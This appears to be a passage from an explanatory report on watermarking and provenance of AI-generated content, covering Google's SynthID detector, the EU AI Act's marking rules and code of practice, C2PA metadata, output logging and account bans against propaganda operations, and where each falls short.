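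A watermark could have changed little here. In the longer texts, a reader might have learned from it that the institute used AI, as many genuine organisations do, but not who was behind the institute or that the researchers' names were misused. Social media posts are often too short to carry a detectable watermark. Phoning one of those researchers would have been more useful than running a detector.

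A watermark would be more useful against a forged leak. Suppose a propagandist uses a chatbot to forge a confidential government paper dated 2015 and sends it to a journalist. No genuine paper from 2015 could contain a chatbot's watermark, so one positive result would expose the forgery, if the watermark had survived the propagandist's editing and the journalist had access to a detector.

### Watermark checking for everyone

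Since 7 October 2026, anyone has been able to use a Google website to check a picture, video or audio file for the company's SynthID watermark. Google had previously restricted the site to selected testers. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced it as a way to identify content from Google's AI and its industry partners' tools. At launch, the site recognised marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow, according to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026).

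OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it would adopt SynthID, starting with images from ChatGPT, Codex (its coding tool) and its interface for outside developers, according to Engadget's *Google's Circle to Search feature*. Two of the largest AI companies now share a detector, which clearly helps anyone who has to check a picture quickly. Coverage is still incomplete. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, also names the voice company ElevenLabs as a partner, but the website covered content from only four companies at launch, and ElevenLabs was not one of them. The website doesn't check text at all.

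Google's SynthID Detector covers four companies, so it may find no watermark in a picture from another company's model. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, stresses that a clean scan cannot prove that a human made the file. A public detector also lets a forger check whether an attack has worked. Google bars bulk queries, which hinders attacks that need thousands of answers, but a forger needs only one query to check a finished picture.

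### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form and to make them detectable as AI-made. This has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to those already on the market since 2 December 2026, according to the official page on the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The law firm Faegre Drinker notes that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

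The code is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), the independent experts who led the drafting, generally ask for both digitally signed metadata (a record of origin attached to the file) and an invisible watermark on pictures, audio, video and formatted documents such as PDFs. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, which signatories must apply to any text longer than 200 tokens. By 2 February 2027, they must also make their watermark detectors work together, for instance through a shared detector or a signal in the file that points to the right one.

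Neither the law nor the code sets a figure for how robust a mark must be. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) defines robustness as accurate detection despite "both common alterations and adversarial attacks". Companies must meet this standard only as far as is technically feasible, and they need not adopt methods that are still experimental. The impossibility results therefore don't put anyone in breach of the law.

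The code's requirements for text are surprisingly demanding. Bontcheva and colleagues class paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back, as "typical processing operations" alongside cropping and recompression, while much of the research treats paraphrasing and back-translation as attacks. Current text watermarks often fail to survive either. Companies can argue that a requirement isn't technically feasible, and until recognised benchmarks exist they may test against their own, subject to review by the authorities, so for now they largely decide for themselves what counts as robust enough. They may also restrict a text watermark detector to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, where its results could mislead the public.

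The rules are weakest where determined misuse is most likely. An open-source AI system must mark its output, but under the Commission's guidelines, someone who publishes only an open-source model for others to build into their own systems has no such duty. Private individuals need not label the deepfakes they post on social media, although the provider of the tool must still mark them. The guidelines also count AI translation as standard editing, which needs no mark. A propagandist can therefore write an article in Russian and have a chatbot translate it, and the provider may lawfully leave the translation unmarked. Yet Nimmo saw better translation as one of the main benefits for such operations. The Commission encourages social media platforms to preserve marks, but the AI Act doesn't require them to.

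By 18 November 2026, the European Commission had listed 103 signatories to the marking part of the code, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. The list does not include the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, or the image company Midjourney. Article 50 binds any company that offers a generative system in the EU, whether or not it has signed the code.

### Other defences and their weaknesses

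Since a missing watermark can't show that a picture is genuine, another approach is to mark genuine pictures. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or editing program attaches a record of a file's origin and edits, and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check that the file hasn't changed since it was signed. Engadget reports that Google adds these records to photos from its Pixel 10 phones and is extending this to the Pixel 8 and 9. According to the press standards body IPTC, C2PA is the only technology that meets the EU code's criteria for signed metadata.

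The legal news service Mondaq notes that copying, reformatting or re-uploading a file can strip these records, so many genuine photographs will lack one. A valid signature can also mislead, because someone can photograph a fake image on a good screen and the camera will correctly sign the new photograph. The institutes warn that metadata may contain information about the person who made the content, so witnesses in dangerous places have reason to be cautious about it.

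An AI company can also keep a log of what its models produce, or compact fingerprints of it, and check suspicious content against these records. An attacker can't remove the records by editing the file, but they cover only one company's models, and repeated paraphrasing makes text harder to match. Privacy is probably the bigger obstacle. Bontcheva and colleagues make logging optional, and require companies that do it to delete entries after a limited period and give users control over what is logged. Propagandists will presumably switch logging off if they can, and entries deleted after a short period can't help identify a forged document that surfaces a year later.

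Closing accounts deals with the operators directly. An AI company sees what its customers ask for over weeks or months, so it can recognise a campaign that a single article would not reveal. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), for example, describes banning accounts of Chinese origin whose operators hid who they were while campaigning against American data centres. But banned operators come back or go elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of a campaign, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for use with other models. A watermark on ChatGPT's output would not have helped there. A company also cannot ban someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, because there is no account to close.

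Combining methods helps most against accidental loss. If sharing strips the metadata from 70% of images and destroys the watermark in 10%, and the two failures are independent, only 7% of images lose both. A deliberate attacker can remove both at once by remaking the image with a model that adds neither. Post-hoc detectors could provide another layer of defence in such cases, but in June 2026 Bontcheva and colleagues judged them not yet mature enough to meet the legal requirements. Using more detectors also produces more false alarms, as Nakajima and Mizuno found when they combined 23.
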